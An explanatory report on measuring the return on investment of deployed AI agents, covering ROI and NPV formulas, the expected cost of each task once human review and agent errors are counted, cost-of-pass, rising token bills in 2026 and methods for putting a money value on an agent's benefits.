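# Measuring the return on investment and business value of deployed AI agents

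## What does it mean for an AI agent to pay for itself?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting with limited human direction. By 2024 companies and hospitals were using agents for customer service, debugging software, trading and sorting patients by urgency. An agent pays for itself when the money it saves or brings in, compared with what would have happened without it, exceeds its total cost to the organisation. Firms have long had formulas for calculating this for other investments, such as a warehouse or a payroll system, but the numbers to put into them are hard to find for agents.

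Managers often face this question when they have to account for an AI bill. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner for human-resources executives in the autumn of 2026, where one guest told of inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value created. This is an anecdote from an unnamed company, and the bill may have covered chat assistants as well as agents. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, $10 million would pay for a hundred people for a year. The company would need savings or extra earnings on about that scale to break even.

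### From benchmark score to profit

*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy. "Agentic AI" generally means several agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it together over a longer time. Businesses commonly use "agent" for both. Deploying an agent means putting it to regular work on real cases rather than testing it.

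Deployed agents can be measured with technical metrics and business metrics. Technical metrics describe the system itself. They include its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), its success rate, its speed, and the number of tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill) it uses. Business metrics describe what the organisation gains or loses, and include cost per case, revenue per visitor and profit. Researchers have mostly collected technical metrics. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents from January 2023 to April 2025 and found technical metrics in 83% of them and economic ones in 30%. The review could not include companies' unpublished evaluations, so firms may know more than the literature suggests.

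A good benchmark score leads to profit only through several steps. The agent must succeed at the firm's own tasks, that success must save time or increase output, and the time or output gained must lower costs or raise revenue enough to increase profit. An agent that processes supplier invoices may fail at any of these steps. It may do well on a benchmark of clean documents but badly on the firm's own invoices, which arrive as crooked scans and refer to contracts the agent cannot open. It may process those invoices correctly but save no time, because clerks check every one. It may save the clerks ten hours a week without lowering costs, because the firm pays the same salaries and has no other use for the hours. And it may lower the invoice department's costs without increasing profit, because the agent's own running costs cancel out the saving or competition forces the firm to pass it on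 in lower prices.

A good result early in the chain is therefore a reason to check the next step, and little more. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Susnjak and Halgamuge, 2026) compares two open-source agent systems on the same prompts. On the 23 prompts with detailed records, the two systems fully completed the same number of tasks, but one took about three times as long and used nineteen times as much memory at its peak. These ratios are of little use to a buyer today because both systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted each prompt once. The paper's caution that time and memory figures "do not establish labour savings or financial return" is still useful. To establish those, the researchers want a field study that also counts setup, supervision, correction, maintenance and the harm from errors.

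*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do professional work, distinguishes three monetary measures: the cost of executing a task, the potential value of the finished work, and the return on deployment after accounting for human oversight. A report that a freelancer would have charged $2,000 for has a potential value of perhaps $2,000, but if an agent writes it for $3 and nobody needed it, the return is minus $3.

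Some companies have rewarded employees for using AI, rather than for what they produced with it. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by the tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Token use is a cost, so rewarding it encourages employees to spend more whether or not their work improves. Both companies had dropped their leaderboards by June 2026.

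### The formulas, and one agent that both pays and does not

Return on investment, or ROI, compares the net gain with the outlay over a stated period:

ROI = (total benefit − total cost) ÷ total cost

The payback period is the time until the accumulated benefits have covered the accumulated costs. When the yearly gain is steady, it is simple to work out:

Payback period = up-front cost ÷ (yearly benefit − yearly running cost)

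Net present value, or NPV, takes account of timing. A dollar that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar now, since the firm could have put today's dollar to work elsewhere. Each future sum therefore shrinks by a discount rate *r*, usually the return the firm could expect from other investments of similar risk. With C₀ for the up-front cost, and B and C for the benefit and the cost in each later year:

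NPV = −C₀ + (B₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (B₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + (B₃ − C₃)/(1 + r)³ + …

A positive result means that the project earns more than the discount rate.

Suppose a company spends $500,000 up front to build an agent and connect it to its systems, then $100,000 a year to run it. The agent produces $300,000 a year in benefits for three years, and then the company retires it. To keep the discounting simple, assume each year's running costs and benefits fall at the end of that year.

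| Year | Benefit | Cost | Net | Running total | Net, discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $500,000 | −$500,000 | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |
| 1 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$300,000 | $181,818 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 | $165,289 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $150,263 |
| Total | $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 | | −$2,630 |

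The company spends $800,000 and gains $900,000, an ROI of 12.5%. Payback takes two and a half years if the gains arrive evenly through the year. But at a discount rate of 10%, the net present value is -$2,630, or about zero, so the company would have done about as well with any other investment returning 10%. The net present value is about $45,000 at a rate of 5% and about -$43,000 at 15%.

All of these figures are correct, so a vendor, a finance director and a sceptical board member could each cite a different one. They could also change the ROI by changing which costs they count. For example, dividing the $100,000 gain by the up-front spending alone gives 20% instead of 12.5%. An ROI figure is close to meaningless without the period it covers and a list of the costs included.

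Company accounts use yet another measure. EBIT, earnings before interest and taxes, is a common gauge of operating profit:

EBIT = revenue − operating costs

Surveys that ask whether AI has raised profits often ask about EBIT because executives already report it, but EBIT is a coarse measure of one agent's value. If the company books the $500,000 as a cost in the first year, the agent lowers EBIT by $300,000 that year and raises it by $200,000 in each of the next two. If accounting rules let the company spread the $500,000 evenly over three years, the agent adds about $33,000 every year. Either way, in a company with an EBIT of $50 million, the effect would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year changes. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* calls the measurement of AI returns "often uncertain, confusing or incomplete", and attributes this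 to the time returns take to show up in a company's income.

### Compared with what?

Every benefit in these formulas is the difference between what happened and what would have happened over the same period without the agent. The unobserved alternative is the counterfactual, which *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, calls "business as usual". In the guide's terms, outcomes that would have happened anyway are deadweight, and only the outcomes that the project itself brings about, its additionality, count in its favour.

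Deadweight, the benefit that would have come without the agent, can make the agent in the example lose money. If a new invoice form was already cutting the clerks' work, a third of the $300,000 annual benefit might have come anyway. The agent's true benefit would then be $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over three years. With costs of $800,000, the ROI would fall from 12.5% to -25%.

Business as usual includes the changes a firm would have made without the agent, such as hiring, reorganising or trying a cheaper tool. A manager who compares the agent with last year's process ignores those changes and will overstate the agent's value. The Treasury warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes a proposal look unduly attractive. It also recommends shortlisting a "do minimum" option, the least that would meet the objective. For invoices, that could be a fixed set of rules in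 the existing software. An agent can easily outperform last year's process and still be a poor purchase compared with those rules.

The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Peck cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the technology sector. Slok's data show flat profit margins and flat revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies outside the seven big technology firms. This is a reason to doubt the grander claims, but it doesn't establish a payoff of zero, because wages, tariffs and interest rates were also changing and nobody knows what margins would have been without AI.

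### Why agents strain the arithmetic

The worked example assumes a fixed running cost of $100,000 a year. That is roughly how a conventional software licence works, but an agent's cost depends on how much people use it and how many steps it takes. *Unlocking agentic value*, by the consultancy EY, describes a customer-service chat that cost $0.04 in 2023 and may by 2026 have become a $1.20 run, in which the system plans, looks things up, calls on subsidiary agents and retries. EY sells advice on managing these costs, and the figures are based on its own observation of its market. The two products also differ, and the $1.20 run may be better value if it settles a complaint that the $0.04 chat merely answered. But a budget based on the old figure would be too low by a factor of thirty. In the worked example, doubling the running cost with no added benefit turns a gain of $100,000 into a loss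 of $200,000.

Landymore reports that Uber capped spending on tokens at $1,500 per employee per month, soon after a senior executive there said that productivity gains were unclear relative to the expense. The cap allows up to $18,000 per employee per year. The full cost of an agent's work includes more than tokens, but those other costs are a large subject of their own.

Prices and models also change too quickly for a three-year forecast to be reliable. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*, reported in November that bills were rising even as token costs fell. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, relayed a similar account from that consultancy's experts, who said that savings per token were not reaching the bottom line. EY adds that providers may be subsidising present prices and could raise them. Newer models make the benefits harder to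 forecast too. If the company in the example retires its agent after two years because a much better product is available, it will have spent $700,000 to gain $600,000, though it can probably reuse some of the up-front work, such as the connections to its own data. A forecast over twelve or eighteen months, redone when the model or the price changes, is more believable than a precise one over five years.

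An agent's costs and benefits can fall in different budgets. For example, the technology department pays for the tokens, the legal department reviews the risks, and the sales team closes deals a day sooner. According to EY, companies learn the true cost only after the work is done, and that cost is spread across budgets they rarely reconcile. The benefits are scattered in much the same way, which may be why someone can receive a $10 million bill with no explanation.

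Some spending gives a firm the chance to do something later, which economists call a real option. For example, a pilot might cost $100,000, earn nothing itself, and have a 30% chance of uncovering a use with a net present value of $500,000. If it fails, the firm stops. The expected value is 0.3 × $500,000 − $100,000, a gain of $50,000, even though the pilot's own ROI is minus 100%. This argument is sound, but managers can easily abuse it by excusing any loss as learning. It holds only if the firm would actually stop after a bad result, and it is far more convincing if someone defined a bad result in writing beforehand.

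### Four kinds of value, and who receives them

EY advises giving every agent a value metric on its first day. EY's suggested metrics range from output and revenue to risk reduction and better decisions. Most entries on such lists fall into four kinds of value.

The most obvious benefit is lower cost, which means the firm spends less on wages, contractors or other software for the same work. More output means the same people finish more, which is worth money only if customers or colleagues want the extra. Better quality or lower risk prevents losses. If an agent that double-checks payments cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million mistake from 3% to 2%, it is worth $20,000 a year on average, though the firm will see no saving in most years. New revenue comes from sales the firm would not otherwise have made, and it should be counted after subtracting the cost of supplying them.

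The four overlap, so a business case can include the same gain twice. An hour that an agent saves a clerk can either lower the wage bill or go into more work, but not both.

The firm that pays for the agent also doesn't get all the value. A worker who finishes a report by three o'clock and spends the rest of the afternoon at an easier pace has benefited, but the employer's profit is unchanged. Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter told Peck that individuals report productivity gains while companies see hardly any results, and both can be true. A customer who gets an answer at midnight instead of the next morning benefits too, whether or not the company can charge for it.

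An agent can also shift value from one party to another without increasing the total. A support agent that makes it hard to reach a human may cut the firm's costs by using up its customers' time. An employer's wage saving is a loss to whoever earned the wage. *The Green Book 2026* asks public bodies to weigh costs and benefits to society as a whole, so it would count the customer's lost time. A company's ROI leaves that time out unless the customer takes their business elsewhere.

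## What does an agent's work cost once failures and checking are counted?

The bill from an AI provider is only part of what an agent costs. Employees also have to connect the agent to other software, check its work, redo what it got wrong and deal with mistakes that nobody noticed in time. Where mistakes are expensive, these other costs can be many times the provider's bill.

### The cost lines

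For an agent that processes supplier invoices, the full list looks something like this:

| Cost line | Example | Usually in the business case? |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Tokens for reading the invoice and for each later step | Yes |
| Tools | Fees for text recognition and database searches | Partly |
| Integration | Connections to the accounting system, access permissions | Yes, for the first version |
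| Data preparation | Cleaning the supplier list, writing down rules that clerks know by heart | Often missing |
| Human review | Clerks' time spent checking the agent's entries | Often missing |
| Repair of failed work | Clerks' time spent redoing rejected entries | Often missing |
| Maintenance | Retesting and new instructions when the provider changes the model | Often missing |
| Harm from uncaught errors | Payments to the wrong supplier, late fees | Nearly always missing |

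Business cases tend to include what suppliers charge for and leave out the work that existing staff take on. The cost of harm from errors is the easiest item to forget because it appears late and irregularly, often in another department's budget. It is also hard to estimate before the agent has made any mistakes.

Integration, data preparation and maintenance cost about the same whether the agent handles a hundred invoices or a hundred thousand. The other costs grow with the number of tasks, so it helps to work them out for a single task first.

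### The expected cost of one task

On every task the firm pays *c* to run the agent and *r* for a person to review the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, in which case there is nothing more to pay. When it fails, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures, and a human then does the task at cost *h*. The remaining failures slip through, and each causes an average loss of *L*. The average cost of a failure is therefore d × h + (1 − d) × L, and the expected cost of a task is:

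Expected cost = c + r + (1 − p) × [d × h + (1 − d) × L]

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, calculate the cost of a delegated task in the same way, as the cost of running the AI, checking its output and redoing the errors that the check finds. They count the loss from failure separately.

Without the agent, a human would do the task for *h*. The agent saves money if its expected cost is lower than that. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even success rate:

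Break-even p = 1 − (h − c − r) ÷ [d × h + (1 − d) × L]

To find how many failures per success an agent can have before it loses the firm money, divide what the firm saves on an average success by what it loses on an average failure. If a typical success saves $30 and a typical failure costs $300, the firm breaks even when the agent fails once for every ten successes.

Suppose a clerk costs $40 per task, the agent costs $2, and review costs $8. Reviewers catch 90% of failures, and an uncaught error costs $500 in one business and $5,000 in another.

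| | L = $500 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving when the agent succeeds | $30 | $30 |
| Average cost of a failure | $86 | $536 |
| Break-even success rate | 65% | 94% |
| Expected cost with a 90% success rate | $18.60 | $63.60 |
| Result compared with a $40 clerk | saves $21.40 | loses $23.60 |

The same agent, with the same reviewers, cuts the cost of a task by more than half in one business and raises it by more than half in the other. The agent fails on 10% of tasks and reviewers miss 10% of those failures, so only one task in a hundred ends with an undetected error. But at $5,000 each, these errors add an average of $50 per task.

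Many firms would not see this in their own figures. The cost per accepted task is everything the firm spends on a piece of work until it is good enough to use, including failures, checking and repair. In both businesses it is $13.60, made up of $10 for the agent and its review and $3.60 for redoing the failures that reviewers catch. A manager who looks only at this figure will think the agent is a bargain in both places, because work with errors that reviewers missed is counted as accepted.

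The firm must also cover fixed costs. If integration and data preparation cost $150,000 and maintenance costs $30,000 a year, these total $240,000 over three years. At a saving of $21.40 per invoice, the firm needs to process about 11,200 invoices to recover that, or roughly 3,700 a year. If it processes fewer, it loses money on the agent even though it saves money on each invoice.

### How much checking is worth paying for

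Review costs four times as much as the agent in this example, so a manager may be tempted to drop it. Without review, every failure becomes an uncaught error and the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × L. Comparing the two formulas shows that review pays when:

r < (1 − p) × d × (L − h)

If an error costs $500, the right-hand side is $41.40, so spending $8 on checking is well worth it. If an error costs only $100, the right-hand side falls to $5.40, and the firm would do better to leave the agent's work unchecked.

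Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions is sometimes better than reviewing all or none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the case where errors spread because later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. The more actions go unreviewed, the more harm each one is likely to do. If the expected harm per action is roughly a third of the cost of a review, the best choice under this model is to review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on an assumed rate of error spread, and few firms know the actual rate for their own processes.

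More careful checking can also turn an agent that loses money into one that saves it. In the $5,000 business, suppose reviewers take twice as long, at $16 per task, and catch 98% of failures instead of 90%. The expected cost falls from $63.60 to $31.92, which is less than the clerk's $40. Improving the agent instead could also bring the cost below $40, but its success rate would have to be above 94%.

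But reviewers do not always check as carefully as their employer would like. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers decide how hard to check by weighing the effort against their own loss from a mistake, which may be smaller than the employer's. Small differences in ability can then move a worker from careful checking to none at all, and a better AI system can make the final work worse because people stop checking. The result is theoretical. If, for example, an upgrade raised the agent's success rate from 90% to 95%, and reviewers responded by spending half as long and catching only half the failures, the expected cost in the $500 business would rise slightly, from $18.60 to $19.50. In the $5,000 business it would more than double, to $132.

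*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when an agent is fit for deployment, treats reliability and operating cost as properties of the agent together with its rules for human oversight. Changing when a person steps in changes both, so a firm can't use a vendor's success rate directly in its own budget.

Review time also limits how much an agent can save, however good it is. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, includes a calculation in which an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it and redoes the task if the draft is unsatisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines that calculation for GPT-5 (2025). The expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model if each task gets one attempt and every failure is fully redone, or 1.39 times as fast with repeated attempts. The speed-up could be larger if failed drafts were trivial to fix, but it could not exceed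 3.56 because reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to about 3.7. OpenAI's announcement mentioned a factor of 100, which counts the model's time but ignores the expert's.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a better model doesn't raise the ceiling by itself, because the ceiling depends on how fast people can review. The invoice example has a ceiling too. Review costs $8 and a clerk costs $40, so even a free, perfect agent would cut the cost by at most a factor of five, unless the firm found a cheaper way to check or felt able to stop checking.

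### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers never reject good work. If they rejected 10% of it and a clerk redid each rejected task, the break-even rate in the $500 business would rise from 65% to 68%.

It also assumes that a clerk must redo every caught failure from the beginning, but often the agent's draft needs only a small correction. If a repair costs $10 instead of $40, the break-even rate falls to 49%. *Counting the Bandages* finds that the GDPval calculation depends most on the assumed cost of fixing a failed draft. A firm can measure this cost by timing a few dozen repairs.

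A more serious omission is human error. Clerks sometimes pay the wrong supplier. If clerks working without review make a $5,000 mistake more than about once in 190 tasks, the 90% agent with its reviewer is cheaper, even counting the mistakes clerks make when they redo the agent's failures. The $23.60 loss in the table therefore depends on clerks making almost no mistakes. A firm should measure its own staff's error rate before rejecting an agent for its error rate.

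The formula also uses one success rate and one average loss for all tasks, but an agent may fail mostly on unusual, high-value invoices, which would make its failures costlier than the formula's average. Firms can send such cases straight to a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which estimates oversight costs before deployment, notes that letting the agent decide more cases lowers the cost of handing work to humans but increases exposure to the agent's errors. The formula also covers only one task at a time, so it leaves out the time a whole team can lose to rework at later stages.

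The calculation is still useful. The result usually depends most on *L* and *d*, and many firms have estimated neither. A rough range for each helps more than a precise token price.

### Cost-of-pass, the price of a correct answer

Researchers who compare models often use a simpler measure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

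Cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If attempts are independent and succeed half the time, a correct answer takes two attempts on average, so it costs twice as much as one attempt. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass (the average cost of a correct answer) of $2.22.

The expected-cost formula gives $18.60 or $63.60 for the same agent. The difference arises because cost-of-pass, in its basic form, assumes that the user knows immediately and at no cost whether an answer is right, tries again if it is wrong, and suffers no harm from wrong answers. These assumptions are nearly true for a programming problem with a complete set of automatic tests, but far from true for an invoice or a legal memo, where checking the answer is much of the work.

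Erol and colleagues also compare models with people. They ran nine models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, as agents on 16 simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. A call-centre worker who earns $20.59 an hour and needs six minutes per task costs $2.06 per task. Using the cheapest option for each task, whether a model or the worker, reduced the average to $0.73. This saving of almost two-thirds assumes that the firm knows beforehand which option is cheapest for each task, and it excludes the cost of review. If the same worker spent four minutes checking each conversation, the review would cancel the saving.

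The paper acknowledges the weakness and demonstrates it with a small model that answers multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the guesser's cost per correct answer was about $0.0002. The figure for the best of the genuine models was $8.07, with a human expert used instead wherever that was cheaper. The guesser's figure is so low because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing. In the $500 business, an agent that was right a quarter of the time would have an expected cost of $72.50 per task even if it were free to run, nearly twice the cost of the clerk.

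The two measures can also lead to different choices about which system to buy. Erol and colleagues find that having a model answer several times and take a vote, or criticise and revise its own work, rarely raises accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens. Suppose such a technique triples the agent's cost to $6 and raises its success rate from 90% to 92%. Its cost-of-pass nearly triples, to $6.52. The technique is a waste in the $500 business, where it adds about $2 per task, but it saves almost $7 per task in the $5,000 business. Erol and colleagues also note that heavier techniques may be worthwhile where errors carry extreme penalties.

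Cost-of-pass is a good way to track the falling price of raw capability, which roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025 on the hardest mathematical tasks in the cost-of-pass study. The study's main results leave out review, tool fees, maintenance and losses from missed errors, although its appendix explains how to add them to the cost of an attempt. A buyer who wants to know what an agent will cost should ask whether the quoted figure includes these costs.

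### Why bills rose in 2026 while tokens got cheaper

A firm's token bill is the number of tasks times the tokens used per task times the price per token. If the price halves but each task uses ten times as many tokens, the bill is five times as large.

Agents use so many tokens because they work in steps, and at each step the model typically reprocesses the record of what has happened so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over a ten-step task and 820,000 over a forty-step task, about fifteen times as many for four times the steps. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and well-designed agents shorten their records, so the real increase is usually smaller, but it is still large enough to make a budget based on chat usage too low.

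Firms also move to models that do more work per attempt. In Erol and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o but about fifty times as much per attempt at a competition mathematics problem. It solved 73% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 15%. o1 was much cheaper once the cost of having a person solve the rest was included. So a finance department can't tell from a rising bill alone whether the firm is wasting money or buying more work at a lower cost per accepted task.

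The spending still surprised many technology companies. In April, Orosz (2026) gathered details from 15 of them for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, and reported that spending on agents had surged within two to three months and exceeded budgets. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found this unsurprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

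Uber responded with the $1,500 monthly cap that Landymore described. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports, citing a company spokesperson, that the limit applies to each coding tool separately. An engineer with two tools could therefore spend $36,000 a year, twice what a single limit per employee would allow. Willison calculates that this is about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States, and suggests that the cap hints at what the tools are worth to Uber. The hint is weak because a cap is only the most a company will tolerate. The typical engineer may spend much less, and the cap is little evidence of what the company gets in return.

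In October, Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was planning cuts to as little as $100 for some teams, according to unnamed people familiar with the change cited in Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Apple was also considering a $25 limit for certain teams, according to Quintet's *Apple Cuts Engineer AI Caps to US$200 a Day* (2026). The $200 limit still allowed $46,000 a year over 230 working days, which was generous by Uber's standard. Some employees said few colleagues had been using the full $300, according to a report relayed by Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026), so the savings may be small. Apple was also encouraging staff to use cheaper models.

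Caps are a sensible way to prevent runaway spending, especially when a firm doesn't know which uses are worthwhile. But they limit *c*, which is often one of the smaller terms in the expected-cost formula. Switching to a model at half the price saves the invoice firm $1 per task, but if that model succeeds 85% of the time instead of 90%, the extra failures cost $4.30 per task in the $500 business and $26.80 in the $5,000 one. A firm that cuts its token bill without tracking failures may be replacing token costs with failure costs that nobody reports.

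About a fifth of firms told McKinsey that operating costs limited their use of AI. Many finance chiefs want both to expand the use of AI and to control costs. In a Deloitte survey reported by ESG Dive, 43% of finance chiefs ranked automating operations with AI and other advanced technology among their top three priorities, and 34% ranked cost efficiency among theirs. Ed Hardy, a finance-services leader interviewed about the survey, suggested that finance chiefs would keep paying for AI tools that let their organisations do new things or work more efficiently, but only up to a point.

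Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), a second-quarter survey of 200 finance chiefs at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, found that uncertainty about AI costs was among their main worries. In the next quarter's survey, *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most said that their organisation would need several business days or longer to pause its use of AI if costs exceeded approved limits.

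These are executives' estimates of a hypothetical event, and firms may deliberately take longer to pause an agent that customers depend on. But if a firm normally spends $10,000 a day on agents and a faulty process triples that, a five-day delay costs an extra $100,000. An automatic limit on each agent would stop the loss sooner, though the firm would then need people ready to take over the work.

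## How do organisations put a money value on what an agent does?

An agent's costs appear in invoices and salaries, but its benefits rarely have a price, so somebody has to decide how many dollars a faster report or a shorter queue is worth. Six methods are common, and they can produce very different values for the same agent. In the formulas below, "extra" and "saved" mean compared with the counterfactual.

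| Method | Formula | Data needed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | Workers × hours saved × hourly cost of labour | Time records or a survey | Treats every saved hour as money |
| Spending removed | Expected spending without the agent − actual spending | Payroll, contracts, supplier invoices | Credits the agent with other cost cuts |
| Extra capacity | Extra cases finished × value of a case | Output, queue length, demand | Assumes that somebody wants the extra output |
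| Added revenue | Extra sales × profit margin on those sales | Sales with and without the agent | Includes sales that would have happened anyway |
| Losses avoided | Cases × fall in the chance of a loss × size of the loss | Records of past losses | Depends on guesses about rare events |
| Activity | Units of activity × price per unit | Usage logs | Counts effort, or even cost, as value |

### Hours saved, worked in full

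The hours method is the easiest to use, because a short survey supplies the only number a firm doesn't already have. Suppose a company gives an agent to 1,000 workers, who each report saving two hours a week. They work 46 weeks a year, an hour of their time costs the company $60, and the agent costs $1.2 million a year in total.

Gain = 1,000 × 2 × 46 × $60 = $5.52 million

ROI = ($5.52 million − $1.2 million) ÷ $1.2 million = 360%

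This assumes that all 1,000 workers use the agent, lose none of the saved time to fixing its mistakes, and turn every saved hour into something the company values. Suppose instead that half of them use it, rework takes up a third of the time they save, and half of what remains goes into useful work.

| Assumption added | Yearly gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| None (the headline figure) | $5.52 million | 360% |
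| Only 50% of workers use the agent | $2.76 million | 130% |
| A third of the saved time goes on rework | $1.84 million | 53% |
| Half of the remaining time goes into useful work | $0.92 million | −23% |

The agent is the same in every row. None of the three assumptions is extreme, but together they remove five-sixths of the gain.

The realisation rate is the share of an estimated gain that becomes lower spending or more useful output. In this example it is:

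Realisation rate = $0.92 million ÷ $5.52 million ≈ 17%

The company breaks even when the realisation rate equals the agent's cost divided by the headline gain, which is $1.2 million ÷ $5.52 million, or about 22%. A manager who can't measure the rate precisely may still be able to judge whether it is above 22%. Raising adoption from 50% to 70% would take the company just past break-even, to an ROI of 7%. Cancelling the 500 licences that nobody uses could raise the ROI more. If licences make up the whole $1.2 million, cancelling them would halve the cost and bring the ROI to 53%.

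Organisations can also discount too much. If the survey covered all 1,000 workers and the non-users answered "zero", the average of two hours already reflects low adoption. If workers subtracted the time they spent on repairs before answering, it already reflects rework too. A saved hour can also be worth more than the worker's hourly cost. A consultant who costs the firm $60 an hour and bills clients $200 brings in $200 for each saved hour that the firm can bill to a client.

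JPMorganChase collects estimates of hours saved but doesn't put them in its business cases. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, told investors at the bank's *2026 Company Update* (2026) that 150,000 employees used its internal AI platform every week and thought they were saving four hours a week. At 46 weeks a year and $60 an hour, that would be worth about $1.66 billion a year. Dimon called such gains "too vague" to credit and said the bank did not see them in reduced headcount. Valuing them at zero is probably too low, but it keeps the bank from spending savings that may never appear.

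Fortune's *Meet the CFO who turned Adobe's finance department into an AI lab* (2026) reports that an agent in the department automatically answered about 300,000 emails in 2025 and saved more than 5,000 hours. That is a plausible one minute per email. At $60 an hour, the time is worth about $300,000. But the agent worked across 19 shared inboxes, so the saving averaged only about five hours a week per inbox. That is hardly enough to cut a post at any one inbox, so the value depends on what the staff did with the time.

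### Methods that start from money or output

A cut in spending is easier to trust because the finance department can check it. If a firm ends a $400,000 outsourcing contract because an agent now does the work, the payments stop. Total spending can still mislead when the amount of work changes. Suppose a firm spent $1 million processing 100,000 invoices last year and $900,000 processing 80,000 this year. Its spending fell by $100,000, but its cost per invoice rose from $10 to $11.25.

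Growth causes the opposite problem. If the firm instead processes 120,000 invoices for $1.05 million, its spending has risen by $50,000, but at the old cost per invoice it would have paid $1.2 million. Accountants call the $150,000 difference cost avoidance. It can be a real gain, though it never appears in the accounts. The $150,000 figure is correct only if 20% more invoices would have required 20% more spending. If the clerks had time to spare, the true figure is smaller.

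Extra capacity is worth something only if the firm uses it. JPMorganChase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors in February 2026 that accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank had risen by 6% in a year. With that increase, the bank could serve the same accounts with 5.7% fewer operations staff, or more accounts with the same staff. Barnum gave the 6% rise as an example of efficiency in general and did not say how much of it came from AI. The gain from clearing a backlog comes only once. If an agent works through 10,000 overdue claims in its first year, a forecast that repeats that gain in the second year will be too high.

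The value of new revenue is what remains after subtracting the cost of supplying the extra sales, which is sometimes close to zero. *Listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls* (Maricic, 2026) cites FedEx, which credited a new AI image-capture process with more than $180 million a year in surcharges. A surcharge costs little to supply, so most of that money is probably profit, paid by FedEx's customers.

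Avoided losses are the hardest to check. Suppose a bank's agent blocks 1,000 suspicious payments averaging $2,000, for an apparent saving of $2 million. If only 400 of the payments were fraudulent, and the bank's older rules would have stopped half of those, the agent prevented $400,000 in losses. It also blocked 600 legitimate payments, inconveniencing the customers who made them. The bank can at least investigate a sample of the blocked payments, but it has almost nothing to check when the avoided loss is a rare disaster.

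Activity counts include tokens used, agents built and "work units" completed, where a unit is whatever step the vendor or the firm chooses to count. To turn these counts into money, someone has to assign a price to each unit. They often use the wage of a person doing the same step, which is also how some benchmarks arrive at dollar values. This price may be unrelated to what the firm gains. JPMorgan, for example, monitors usage rather than trying to maximise it. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that the bank was advising workers to think twice about their AI usage. Usage logs are still good for finding failures, because an agent that nobody uses has no value, whatever return was projected.

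### Business Impact Efficiency

Researchers have tried to standardise the conversion into money. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose eleven metrics, one of which is economic. They work for Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Their economic metric is Business Impact Efficiency, or BIE:

BIE = money value of a KPI ÷ operating cost of the agent

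A key performance indicator (KPI) is a result that a firm chooses to track, such as the time lawyers spend reviewing contracts. In the paper's example, an agent that saves $15,000 in processing costs and uses $300 of computing has a BIE of 50. The same figures give an ROI of 4,900%, because ROI is BIE minus one.

The paper assigns each KPI a price: $150 for an hour of legal review, $1,000 for a percentage point of audit accuracy and $800 for a percentage point on a marketing campaign's conversion rate. Its operating cost includes tokens, tool calls and $5 per human intervention, but omits integration, maintenance and harm from errors. Agreeing on prices before a trial is good practice because it stops managers from picking flattering ones afterwards. But the prices can't be the same for every firm, since an extra percentage point of conversions could be worth a few hundred dollars to a small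 shop and millions to a large one.

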